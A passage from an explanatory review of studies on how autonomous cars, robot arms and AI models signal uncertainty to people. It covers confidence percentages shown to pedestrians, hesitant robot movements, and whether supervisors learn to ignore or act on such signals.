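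Participants found the percentage display easier to notice and more intuitive than the uneven braking, and it made them feel safer and trust the car more. Nineteen of the 26 preferred it. Even so, four people thought the number was the car's battery charge, and one at first took the display for an advertisement. Seven understood the number as confidence or certainty, and six as how accurately the car had detected them. Seven read the uneven braking as hesitation or uncertainty, but others thought the car had a fault or was changing its mind.

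These ratings are weak evidence of whether either signal would prevent accidents. The percentages did not come from a model, and the car stopped just as safely at 20 per cent as at 90, so its doubt was only simulated. The cars showing percentages also braked smoothly, and Luo and colleagues suggest that this may be why the car showing 20 per cent seemed more confident, on average, than the cars that braked unevenly. Every crossing included some display of confidence or doubt, so the study can't show whether pedestrians are better off with such a display than without one.

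The interviews also suggest that pedestrians would use the same number in different ways. One said they would feel safe to cross at 90 per cent and would wait at 20, while another said even 95 per cent felt insecure. The cautious reading makes more sense, because a car with calibrated confidence would be wrong about one pedestrian in ten when it showed 90 per cent, and few people would cross at those odds if they thought of the number that way. Twelve participants said that showing the car's uncertainty made them feel safer, and ten said it made them feel less safe.

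### Robot arms that pause and back away

A robot arm usually has no face and often no screen, but people nearby can see it move. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) animated an arm reaching towards an object in four ways, intended to look confident, curious, hesitant and fearful. The hesitant arm started slowly, paused five times and backed away three times, by five centimetres each time. The confident arm paused once and never backed away.

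Fifty-five viewers described each robot arm in their own words and then chose a label. For the hesitant arm, 34 chose "hesitant" and 14 "fearful", and the most common word in their own descriptions was "confused". The confident arm was easier to recognise, and 47 viewers labelled it correctly. The curious arm, which paused to look at the object from different sides, seemed hesitant to 13 viewers. Robots that gather more information before acting might therefore seem more doubtful than they are.

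In a second test, viewers compared pairs of animations that differed in one respect. Of the 55 viewers, 54 thought the arm that backed away more often was more hesitant. Longer pauses and slower starts also made the arm look more hesitant, but the same changes made the fearful arm look more fearful. People may therefore see that something is wrong without knowing what. That can be enough to make someone look over, as with the remark by Norman's imagined first officer.

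Recognition is probably less reliable outside the experiment. Viewers saw all four animations together and chose from a list that included the four intended labels, so they could have worked out some answers by elimination. The researchers also set every pause by hand. They showed that people can recognise hesitant movement, but not that a robot's real uncertainty would produce it at the right moments.

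Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026), in *Dance2Hesitate*, are collecting examples from which robots could learn to move hesitantly. Eleven dancers guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks, with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The researchers have not yet tested the movements on observers, and they caution that a pause may suggest care in one setting and a malfunction in another. They cite an experiment by Hough and Schlangen in which observers judged a robot's uncertainty more reliably when the robot was designed to show it in its movements. Bector and colleagues mention an experiment by van den Brule and colleagues that is closer to doubt that tracks error, because the robot made warning movements before it performed poorly. These movements gave people more appropriate expectations of the robot.

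### Whether people learn to ignore doubt

People may also ignore doubt when it is frequent or uninformative. Participants in the puzzle study took nearly random hedges far too seriously, but they never found out which moves were right, so they couldn't learn that the hedges were unreliable. Users of a real system sometimes do find out. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, who found that a model's stated confidence affected how far people believed it, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Hedges that often turn out to be needless would therefore probably lose their effect over time.

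Experience with a robot can have a similar effect. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel networks. Sometimes it stalled against a wall or went back over ground it had already covered. These delays were visible on the supervisor's screen, though nobody had added them as a signal. They resembled the slow, unsteady work of an inexperienced human operator. Each participant could step in once per mission by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

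The 11 novices usually stepped in at an obvious sign such as a stalled robot, significantly earlier than the more experienced participants, who waited until the robot was closer to being truly stuck. The more experienced participants had learned which delays mattered. One with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself. After experienced participants stepped in, the robot generally explored more ground than it did alone, while the novices' help made no significant difference. However, only five participants were experienced, and in one of the four missions the robot did better without human help.

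Nearly everyone said they would help if the robot asked, and most, especially the novices, preferred being asked to having to notice a problem themselves. But people don't necessarily pay attention to every kind of signal. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nicholas Conlon and colleagues in which novices ignored the confidence levels that a robot reported. A question is harder to ignore than a number on a screen because the robot stops and waits for an answer. However, answering takes somebody's time even when the robot would have been right, which is how Waymo's remote assistants fell behind in San Francisco.

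People can also respond to a useful signal without making better decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Poelitz and colleagues, people were more willing to accept a model's recommendations when its confidence score was high. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases with low confidence scores were hard for them too.
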